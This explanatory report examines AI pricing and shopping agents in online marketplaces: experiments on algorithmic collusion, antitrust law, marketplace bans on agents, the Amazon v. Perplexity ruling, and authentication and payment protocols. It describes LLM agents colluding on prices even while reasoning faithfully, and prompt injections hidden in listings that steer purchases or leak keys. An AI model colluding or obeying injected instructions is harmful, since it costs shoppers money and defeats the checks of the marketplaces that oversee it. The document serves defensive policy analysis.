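Each average comes from only three runs, and the instructions again had the larger effect. Moral training lowered GPT-4o's price by 20 cents, while changing its instructions lowered it by 31 cents. It is also unclear why moral training worked, because two sellers who ask what would happen if both acted the same way would seem to have reason to set a high shared price. A seller also has little reason to choose an agent that earns less, so a marketplace would probably have to require the training.

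### Written bans and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that a monitoring program enforces. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms could each make two products, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

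In the first condition, agents simply maximized profit. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program with fixed thresholds monitored production for signs such as each firm specializing in one product. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Agents received notice of their status every round and could return to good standing.

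The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models in matched and mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far production departed from the competitive pattern.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban in place. Garra's warning worked better, perhaps because it mentioned monitoring, but the models and markets were also different.

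According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties deter collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of detection, S the size of the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. In the cable example, each shop gains $2.25 a day by colluding at $5.50. If the marketplace detects one day of collusion in ten, the penalty has to be at least $22.50, which is more than a whole day's profit.

The experiment's main weakness is that the program penalized much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid those patterns and colluded in some other way. Enforcement was also heavy, with at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. On a real marketplace, some sellers specialize because they are good at making one thing, and a program that flags specialization as possible collusion would sometimes fine them. A marketplace should therefore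 have a person review such cases before fining a seller.

Reading agents' reasoning is not a sufficient check either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that an agent can describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level.

### Less data, slower prices and more varied software

A marketplace can also limit the data pricing agents can use. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices rose less when only one agent had access to its rival's prices. But prices are public, so hiding them from sellers would mean hiding them from shoppers too. A marketplace can more easily stop shared pricing tools from pooling private data, such as sales, stock levels and planned price changes. That restriction hurts honest newcomers most, because they have little history of their own to help them estimate demand.

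The marketplace's own price suggestions need the same scrutiny. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used its private knowledge of demand to recommend prices to sellers with pricing algorithms. The recommendations reduced consumer surplus by 31% on average.

Limiting the cable shops to weekly price changes would hardly weaken their agreement. Johnson and colleagues point out that fast repricing has the same effect as patience, so slower repricing should make coordination harder. But at an interest rate of 10% a year, the weekly discount factor is 0.998, and the shops need only 0.53 to sustain the agreement.

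A common schedule for price changes would address prices that rise without collusion. When one cable shop changed its price weekly and the other followed immediately, they charged $4.21 and $4.05 without colluding. If both had to set prices at the same moment, neither could follow the other within the period, and the competitive price would return to $4. But the schedule would hurt sellers whose circumstances change quickly. Someone with unsold tickets on the afternoon of a concert can't wait until the next day to cut the price. The marketplace could allow cuts at any time and delay only increases, but this would also let colluding sellers punish a price cut immediately.

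The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing different pricing software prevents collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program, but not when it faced a smaller language model. In the Cournot experiment, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. With no rules, the mixed pairs had average grades of 2.93 to 3.60, and the identical pairs 2.80 to 3.20. Requiring sellers to use different brands of AI model would offer little protection, and would force some honest sellers to use a worse or more expensive tool.

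### What competition law can reach

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If two agents merely watch each other's public prices and avoid undercutting, there is usually no agreement for the law to prohibit. But if sellers' agents agreed by email not to sell below $2.15, as in one of the vending-machine games, the emails could be evidence of an agreement.

Sellers may also break the law if they coordinate through a shared software supplier. The US government argued this in its case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used private data from competing landlords, including new leases and expected occupancy. The government alleged two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share this data and the other to use software that the landlords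 knew would align their prices.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). North Carolina's own case was still active at the time, WSOC-TV reported. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use private data from competing properties.
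- RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
- Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

As an exception, RealPage can use another owner's data for owners without two years of comparable data of their own. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for competing owners in one area. A marketplace could copy this exception to help new sellers, for example by giving them old figures from a different product category.

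The settlement with RealPage doesn't bind other software companies. The case ended without a trial, so it didn't establish that the government's theory was right. The settlement also does little about agents that rely on public prices, which RealPage's software can still use. Critics quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

California went further with Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. Lawsuits are easier to start because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts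 that tend to rule out independent action. But two sellers whose separate agents only react to each other still haven't made an agreement.

European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can apply to looser forms of coordination, though firms may still adapt independently to their rivals' prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a seller can't escape liability by blaming the software. UK law has a similar prohibition. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, a company that sold posters on Amazon's UK site, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other and using repricing software to carry out the agreement.

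A marketplace can also cause sellers to coordinate. In Lithuania, the operator of the travel booking system E-TURAS sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly.

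## Which agents marketplaces let in, and what courts allow

A marketplace can enforce its rules on pricing, reviews or messages against agents only if it has some control over which agents it lets in. In 2026, large marketplaces differed on which outside agents to admit. In August, a US appeals court weakened one of the laws Amazon had used to keep outside agents out.

### What the terms permit

An agent can browse (search and read listings), buy, or sell. A marketplace can have good reasons to allow one of these and forbid another.

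eBay's User Agreement applies one clause to all three. The older version already prohibited robots, scrapers and other automated means of access for any purpose without eBay's express permission, as Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, shows by printing the old and new wording side by side. The version in force since February 20, 2026 adds three examples: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

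The clause covers more than the autonomous shopping agents that Fortune (2026) describes it as banning. Ordering without review is only an example of what it covers. An agent that searches for a used film camera every night is also an automated means of access, and so is one that asks its user before paying. But eBay can give permission, so the clause doesn't exclude agents permanently.

eBay had put similar words in its robots.txt file in December 2025, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). A robots.txt file gives instructions to crawlers and other automated visitors, but it can't force them to comply. The instructions for eBay's cart pages exclude every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, according to CX Network, so at least one outside company has an exemption. In a statement quoted there, eBay said that its rules let it protect buyers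 and sellers and set usage limits.

Depop, a secondhand fashion marketplace that eBay bought from Etsy in 2026, will adopt almost the same clause on January 1, 2027, but only for US users. *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* (Morton, 2026) reports that the terms for other countries keep an older restriction on bots and third-party software but don't mention shopping agents. Depop does allow sellers to use cross-listing tools, which post one item on several sites, if they promptly remove items that sell elsewhere and refund any buyer who paid for something already gone. This exception is a useful model because it permits a specific activity and makes the seller responsible for the most likely mistake.

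Amazon has separate rules for sellers and shoppers. Its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require every AI agent that accesses its services for sellers to identify itself as an automated system, comply with a new Agent Policy, and stop if Amazon asks. Agents that meet these conditions can stay, so the title of EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* overstates the change. The agreement also forbids using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. Depending on how Amazon interprets this, it could affect pricing programs that learn from sales on the site.

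Sellers immediately asked what counts as an agent. One uses software that collects new orders and sends tracking numbers back to Amazon, and another pays a service to claim reimbursements for goods lost in Amazon's warehouses. PPC Land (2026) found no official answer in the forum thread, and no stated level of automation at which software becomes an agent. Amazon also didn't describe how it would decide when to cut off access. A seller who depends on a repricing tool could therefore lose it without knowing which rule the tool broke.

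Amazon is much stricter with shoppers' agents. In November 2025 it blocked two more of OpenAI's bots, including the one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail (2025). This stops some agents from reading listings at all, even if a person would make the purchase.

| Marketplace | Browsing | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |
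| Depop (US, from January 2027) | Needs permission | Needs permission | Cross-listing tools allowed; other automation needs permission |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents | Blocks outside agents | Allowed if the agent identifies itself, follows the Agent Policy and stops on request |

Other companies let agents do more. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that Target allows agents to browse in some cases and blocks them in others, and that Shopify has opened a catalog of a billion listings to shoppers' agents. An agent's maker still needs approval from Shopify and each merchant. Shopify has less at stake than a marketplace when an order goes wrong, because each merchant runs its own shop and handles its own customers.

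### How Amazon and eBay blocked Muse

On September 20, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Muse less than two weeks after its launch, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. Meta refused, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). Shoppers who send Muse to Amazon now get a message that the agent isn't authorized.

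Amazon said it blocked Muse for breaking its conditions of use by not identifying itself, according to The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026). It also accused Muse of capturing customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent never sees passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) calls these accounts partly contradictory, but both could be true. Meta stores the passwords in its own cloud, so Amazon can still object that another company holds its customers' login details, even if the agent never sees them.

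Amazon would probably have kept Muse out even if it had identified itself. According to TechSpot, an Amazon spokesman told Forbes that shopping applications should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Under that standard, even an agent that identifies itself has to leave if Amazon doesn't want it. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. It has a commercial reason to keep people on its own pages, where it sold $68 billion of advertising in 2025.

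eBay's block was less complete and harder to understand. One Muse user had spent several weeks getting a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on condition. Then the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. The Verge tried other searches and found that access came and went as of November 12, according to Apetrei. In some cases, Muse sent people to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. A shopper who lands on a copy may see an old price, or may be on a cloned shop run by a fraudster, so a block can expose buyers to a risk that eBay's own site would have spared them.

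At first, eBay spokesperson Sybille St. Arromand declined to say whether the company had recently added limits. She said eBay was selective about outside agents, had restricted some for scraping or for training on its data, and was talking to potential partners. After The Verge published its story, she added that eBay had no blanket ban and permitted AI search, discovery and "certain agent-assisted navigation". She didn't explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment.

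That explanation seems to conflict with the User Agreement, which forbids all automated access without express permission. If eBay tolerates some browsing by agents, developers can't learn from the terms how much. The watch collector's digest may have looked like harmful scraping, or eBay may have changed its mind about Muse. Better terms would list the kinds of browsing eBay permits and require it to give a reason when it withdraws access.

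Some people still get their agents past restrictions at sites such as eBay, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026). A ban is therefore likely to reduce agent traffic rather than end it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity, from complaint to injunction

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over shopping agents started about a year before it went to court. Perplexity agreed to stop sending agents to the site, but started again when it released its Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's traffic that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, without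 success.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under two laws against unauthorized computer access, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026). They were the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute, and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

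To win a civil claim under the CFAA, a company has to prove all of the following, as the law firm Cooley sets out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
- the defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it
- the defendant obtained information by doing so
- the computer was a protected one, a category that includes Amazon's servers
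- the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Chesney considered the question close. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity needs Amazon's permission to use Amazon's computers, even when a shopper has let it use their account.

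The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, suspended the injunction that same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### Why the court held that the shopper accessed Amazon

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove even the first item on the list, because the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

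The judges looked closely at how a request travels. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarizes the court's account, which looks like this when a shopper wants a film camera:

1. The shopper asks the Assistant to find one on Amazon.
2. The browser on the shopper's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
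5. The Assistant clicks the button in the shopper's browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's servers. Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entry.

Amazon also argued that Perplexity itself gained access, using the Assistant as a tool. The judges agreed that the Assistant is a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which they read as a person or company, not software. But they held that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using the Assistant.

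This is the most debatable step. The shopper asks for a camera under $150, and Perplexity's servers then choose every click. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The court responded in its opinion that the Assistant can't work without the user's direction. But it also can't work without Perplexity's instructions, so the two companies disagree mainly about which contribution is decisive.

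The judges also favored Perplexity because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in favor of the accused (the rule of lenity). If Perplexity's access to Amazon had violated the CFAA, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of helping. The court thought Congress hadn't meant to make criminals of people who let software do their shopping. Judge John Hinderaker had said at the hearing that the law dates from 1986 and was "not really built" for AI.

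Neither of the main precedents fits exactly. In *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's computer. The court in that case focused on permission and largely assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension only collected data that was already on the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but the judges found the two alike in the relevant respect because neither company's servers communicated directly with the website.

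Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but the claim still depends on which person caused the access. The panel concluded that the two claims "rise and fall together" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. That worry is reasonable, since models have often favored a listing because of its position on the page, but the harm would fall mainly on the shopper, who chose to use the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

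On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing in which the full Ninth Circuit would reconsider the injunction (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then continued in the district court, where the facts could still turn out differently because the appeal concerned only a temporary order.

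### Why the ruling may not protect Muse

Muse runs in Meta's data center, so one of Meta's computers connects directly to the marketplace, a fact missing from Perplexity's case. The judges limited their decision to the Assistant, and Cooley notes that direct communication between servers, or greater control by the AI company, could lead to a different result.

Meta could still argue that each user is operating a rented computer, the virtual machine on which that user's Muse runs. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls a similar question about video recorders that the cable company Cablevision ran on its own equipment. The court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, so it doesn't settle who "accesses" a website, but it shows that owning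 the machine doesn't always make a company responsible for what customers do with it.

Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, observed that the ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on the shopper's own device. This design is the safest for developers in court, but it makes agents harder to tell apart from shoppers and gives marketplaces the least information.

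### What marketplaces can still do

The decision concerned whether Amazon could use anti-hacking laws against Perplexity, and it didn't give agents a right to enter. A few weeks later, Amazon blocked Muse by technical means. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to rely on their contracts and on measures such as bot detection and rate limits.

Contracts are the most obvious legal alternative. In a footnote, the court wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shopper who accepts those terms and then sends an agent may be in breach, and Amazon could close the account. But suing thousands of its own customers for the way they shop would be expensive and unpopular for Amazon. To sue Perplexity for breach of contract, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms.

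A company that loses a hacking claim can still win on contract, at least against a defendant that broke an agreement it had made itself. In an earlier case, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA because the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data wasn't access without authorization. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

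The Ninth Circuit's ruling also left other claims open, including torts. Tortious interference means wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract, for example by encouraging customers to break it. That claim would fit the facts fairly well, because Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't allowed. Trespass to chattels means interfering with another's property, in this case Amazon's servers. Amazon's complaint claimed that agent traffic imposes costs on its advertising systems, but a court might doubt that a few page requests from a shopper's browser do much damage to a server. Wilson Sonsini also mentions the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works, and Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition.

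In 2007, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As Goldman reads the case, the brokers ran the software, and RMG helped them avoid blocks by routing their requests through many internet addresses. He asks whether the Perplexity ruling means Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon needs a different claim. The comparison suggests that an agent's maker takes on more legal risk when it helps users hide than when it only supplies a tool.

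### A ban, an approved list or open access

A marketplace now has three main policy choices. It can ban outside agents, admit only those it has approved, or admit any agent that meets published conditions.

The best argument for a ban is that a business should be able to decide whom it deals with, especially while it can't reliably tell what an agent has permission to do. Small companies want this choice too. When Amazon tested Buy For Me, an agent that buys from other companies' websites for customers in Amazon's app, small businesses complained that it used their product data without consent, according to Morton. A ban also loses a marketplace few sales at present, because agents still place few orders. Discussing eBay's terms, an analyst told the E-Commerce Times that people researching products with AI and then clicking through already mattered more than purchases by agents.

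But a ban punishes honesty. Suppose an agent's maker earns $1 from each order, and the marketplace catches 30% of orders from disguised agents. Under a ban, an agent that identifies itself earns nothing, and a disguised one earns 70 cents on average. If the marketplace instead admits agents that meet its conditions, an honest agent earns $1 minus the cost of meeting them. More generally, being honest pays if

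c < qV,

where c is the cost of the conditions per order, q the chance that the marketplace catches a disguised agent, and V the value of an order to the agent's maker. In this example, the conditions can cost up to 30 cents. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which would make hiding less attractive, but it explains why Perplexity had little reason to label its traffic for a site that intended to block it.

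An approved list gives the marketplace more control over the agents it admits. The marketplace knows which company to call when an agent floods sellers with offers, and it can demand records of what the agent did. A company that could lose its approval will probably take more care. eBay's talks with partners and its exemption for Google's shopping bot suggest it is moving in this direction. The same analyst thought eBay wanted agents to be "permissioned, authenticated, and measurable".

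A list of approved agents is weak because someone has to choose who is on it. A large AI company can negotiate with fifty marketplaces, but a three-person startup can't, even if its agent finds better products. Developers who can't get approval also have as much reason to hide their agents as they would under a ban. And a marketplace with its own shopping agent has a conflict of interest when it judges competitors. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a chance to appeal would reduce these problems but not remove them.

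Open access with conditions leaves the choice of agent to the shopper. This fits the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court and argues that users operate these tools. A new agent must behave well but doesn't need a business relationship with the marketplace. Amazon already takes roughly this approach to sellers' agents, so it evidently considers conditional access possible. The main objection is practical, because the conditions mean little if an agent expelled for harassing sellers can return the next day under another name. Open access therefore depends on reliable identification, and a small marketplace may not have the staff to check thousands of unfamiliar agents.

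The best policy depends on what the agent is doing. Reading public listings at a moderate pace exposes sellers to little risk and may bring them buyers, so marketplaces should generally let any agent do it if it identifies itself and stays within a rate limit. Buying and bargaining involve other people's money and time, so a marketplace has good reason to start with approved agents and admit others as it becomes able to verify who they act for. Agents that only help a person fill in a form could have easier terms than those that order on their own.

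The argument for this mixed policy relies more on incentives than on measured results. A marketplace could test it by opening browsing to agents in one product category, then comparing complaints from sellers, server load and completed sales with those in a similar category that stays closed. If honest agents bring in few sales and sellers receive many more complaints, eBay's requirement of permission for everything would look more sensible.

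## Proving who an agent acts for and what it may do

A marketplace that admits some agents and refuses others needs a way to tell them apart. When an agent offers $120 for the used film camera, the seller or the marketplace may want to know four things:

- which software made the offer
- which company or person runs that software
- which shopper it acts for
- what that shopper has allowed it to do

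Who runs an agent, who it acts for and what it may do are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. A well-known company may be running the agent for a thief who has stolen a shopper's password. Or the shopper may be genuine but have asked the agent only to find cameras, not to bid on them.

Programs usually identify themselves with a User-Agent string, a line of text sent with each request to a website. It can't reliably answer any of the four questions, because a program can send any text. A scraper, for example, can call itself Muse. Legitimate agents may also go by another name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that many agents run on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and may identify themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly. Amazon requires sellers' agents to identify themselves,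 but without a way to check the name, the rule works only when agents identify themselves accurately.

Internet addresses are harder to fake, but they often lead to the wrong company because many agents run on rented computers whose addresses belong to the cloud company. An agent's maker could instead agree on a password with each marketplace, but this takes a separate arrangement with every site. Passwords also leak, and the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) warns that any secret that has to be copied eventually will.

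### A signed request, step by step

An agent's operator can use a digital signature to prove its identity without sharing a secret. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a standard for signing web requests called HTTP Message Signatures. Its Web Bot Auth working group is adapting the standard for bots and agents. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current draft.

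Suppose a small company runs an agent that looks for used cameras. A signed request works like this:

1. The company creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.
2. When the agent requests a listing, the company's software signs parts of the request. These include at least the marketplace's domain and the address of the public key. The signature also carries the times at which it was made and will expire.
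3. The marketplace fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part or used a different private key.
4. The marketplace refuses expired signatures. It can also require a nonce, a code that the agent may use only once. If someone copies the request and sends it again, the marketplace finds the nonce in its records and refuses.

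Nonces are optional, and without them a copied signature can be reused. If the signature covers only the marketplace's domain, it is valid for any request to that site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Someone who found a signed search request in a leaked log could attach its signature to an order. For orders, a marketplace should require a nonce and a signature that covers the exact page, the type of request and the contents of the order. The draft allows a site to ask for all of these.

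A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the request. The marketplace can reasonably treat the request as Meta's if the public key is on Meta's website, but it learns very little if the key is on a domain that someone registered yesterday. The marketplace also has to take the operator's word for which AI model is running, even though models differ a great deal in how they choose and bargain.

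Signatures stop impersonation, but they don't stop an operator with a bad record from starting again. A company that a marketplace has expelled for pestering sellers can buy another domain for about $10 and publish a new key. Meunier and Major accept this because their protocol is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognize them. Such an operator can build a good record and keep it when it replaces its keys, since the record is tied to its address rather than to a key.

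Stolen keys are a more serious problem, because a thief's requests pass every check until the company removes the public key from its website and each marketplace discards its saved copy. In one of the draft's examples, a site may keep that copy for a day, and the protocol has no faster way to cancel a key. The company should store the private key where the AI model can't read it, or a prompt injection might cause the agent to reveal it.

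Companies have begun adopting the standard, but it isn't finished. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and that the infrastructure companies Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can check signatures for the sites they serve. It gives April 30, 2026 as the deadline for sending the specifications to the IETF's leadership for approval. In September the working group was still on the first draft under its own name. Marketplaces will therefore keep receiving unsigned requests from honest agents, as well as from people, and shouldn't treat a missing signature as evidence of bad intent.

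### Permission through the shopper's account

Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the shopper. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a separate key, because sites could use it to track that person. All of an operator's customers may therefore share one key, and if a marketplace blocks that key, it blocks all of those customers.

Marketplaces can find out whom an agent acts for by using OAuth 2.0, a familiar standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's email without having the password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, to agents instead of inventing new ones. The shopper would sign in on the marketplace's own page and choose what the agent may do, such as search and send messages but not buy. The marketplace would then give the agent a token, a code tied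 to that account and those permissions.

The marketplace could then suspend one shopper's agent without affecting anyone else's, and the shopper could cancel the agent's access in the account settings. OAuth would also address one of Amazon's complaints about Muse, because Meta would no longer need to store Amazon passwords. But OAuth works only if the marketplace cooperates. The permissions are also usually broad, so permission to buy doesn't by itself limit the agent to one pair of headphones for up to $85.

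### An $80 purchase under Google's protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles this more specific kind of permission. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. Every purchase involves a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment.

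Suppose a shopper wants a particular model of headphones for no more than $85 and doesn't want to wait for the price to fall. The purchase would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. The checkout mandate allows one pair, in black or blue, from either of two shops. The payment mandate allows up to $85, paid to one of those shops from a particular card.
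2. A screen with no AI model behind it, called a trusted surface, shows the limits to the shopper. The shopper approves them with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. Two days later, one shop cuts its price to $80. The agent fills a cart there, and the shop signs a record of the order.
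4. The agent writes two closed mandates for exactly this order and signs them with its own key. They include a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks that $80 is within the limit and that the shop is on the list, then issues a payment token for this order.
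6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the goods against the shopper's limits, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A shopper who is available at checkout can approve the $80 order directly, so the agent doesn't need an open mandate. A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can also ask for the shopper's approval.

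AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to run the checks, even if the shop or the wallet otherwise uses an agent. This code always gives the same result for the same input, so a persuasive message from a shopping agent can't make the wallet accept $90.

AP2 suits a single shop selling new goods better than it suits a marketplace. It limits what an agent may buy to a list of product codes, and no code covers every used film camera in working order. A shopper who wanted one would have to approve particular listings in advance or be available at checkout. AP2 also has no separate role for a marketplace that hosts other sellers. If a mandate named only the marketplace as the merchant, the agent could buy from any seller there, so marketplaces that adopt AP2 should require mandates to name the individual seller.

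### A valid mandate for a bad purchase

A mandate limits what an agent can buy, but doesn't make it choose well. Suppose the second shop sells the same headphones for $84, doesn't accept returns, and has hidden an instruction in its listing. The instruction may lead the agent to buy there instead of paying $80 at the first shop. The purchase would still pass every check because the headphone model, the shop and the price are all within the mandate's limits.

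AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to cap the damage. The cap is $85 for the headphones but $1,000 for a mandate that lets an agent buy household goods over a year, and many small bad choices under that mandate could go unnoticed.

The standard limits also can't restrict the delivery address, though they can restrict the shop, the goods, the card, the amount, the date, and how often the agent may pay. A thief who stole the agent's key and its open mandates could order the headphones to a different address and stay within all of these limits. Developers can define additional limits, and an address is an obvious one to add. Until they do, shops should ask for the shopper's approval when an agent orders to a new address.

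An agent could also use one open mandate to buy the headphones twice. Under AP2, the ordinary code around the model must not sign a second order until the first has been rejected. Payment companies may refuse duplicates but don't have to. If that code works properly, a fooled model can't get around the rule, but a dishonest operator could change the code. Wallets should therefore refuse duplicates themselves.

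Stopping a hijacked agent is also hard. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which describes a competing system, objects that removing an agent from AP2's list of trusted agents requires a manual update at every payment processor. This criticism uses terms from an older version of AP2. The current version recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long a hijacked agent could misuse them, and that agents let users manage active mandates. It still doesn't define a way to cancel a mandate everywhere at once.

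### Visa, Mastercard and Muse's one-time card

Card networks start instead by checking whether the agent itself is trustworthy. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. An agent's maker first applies to Visa, which vets the agent, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent then signs its requests to shops, using the same standard as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop checks the signature, and mentions other signatures that help the shop recognize the customer and take payment. American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth, according to Digital Transactions.

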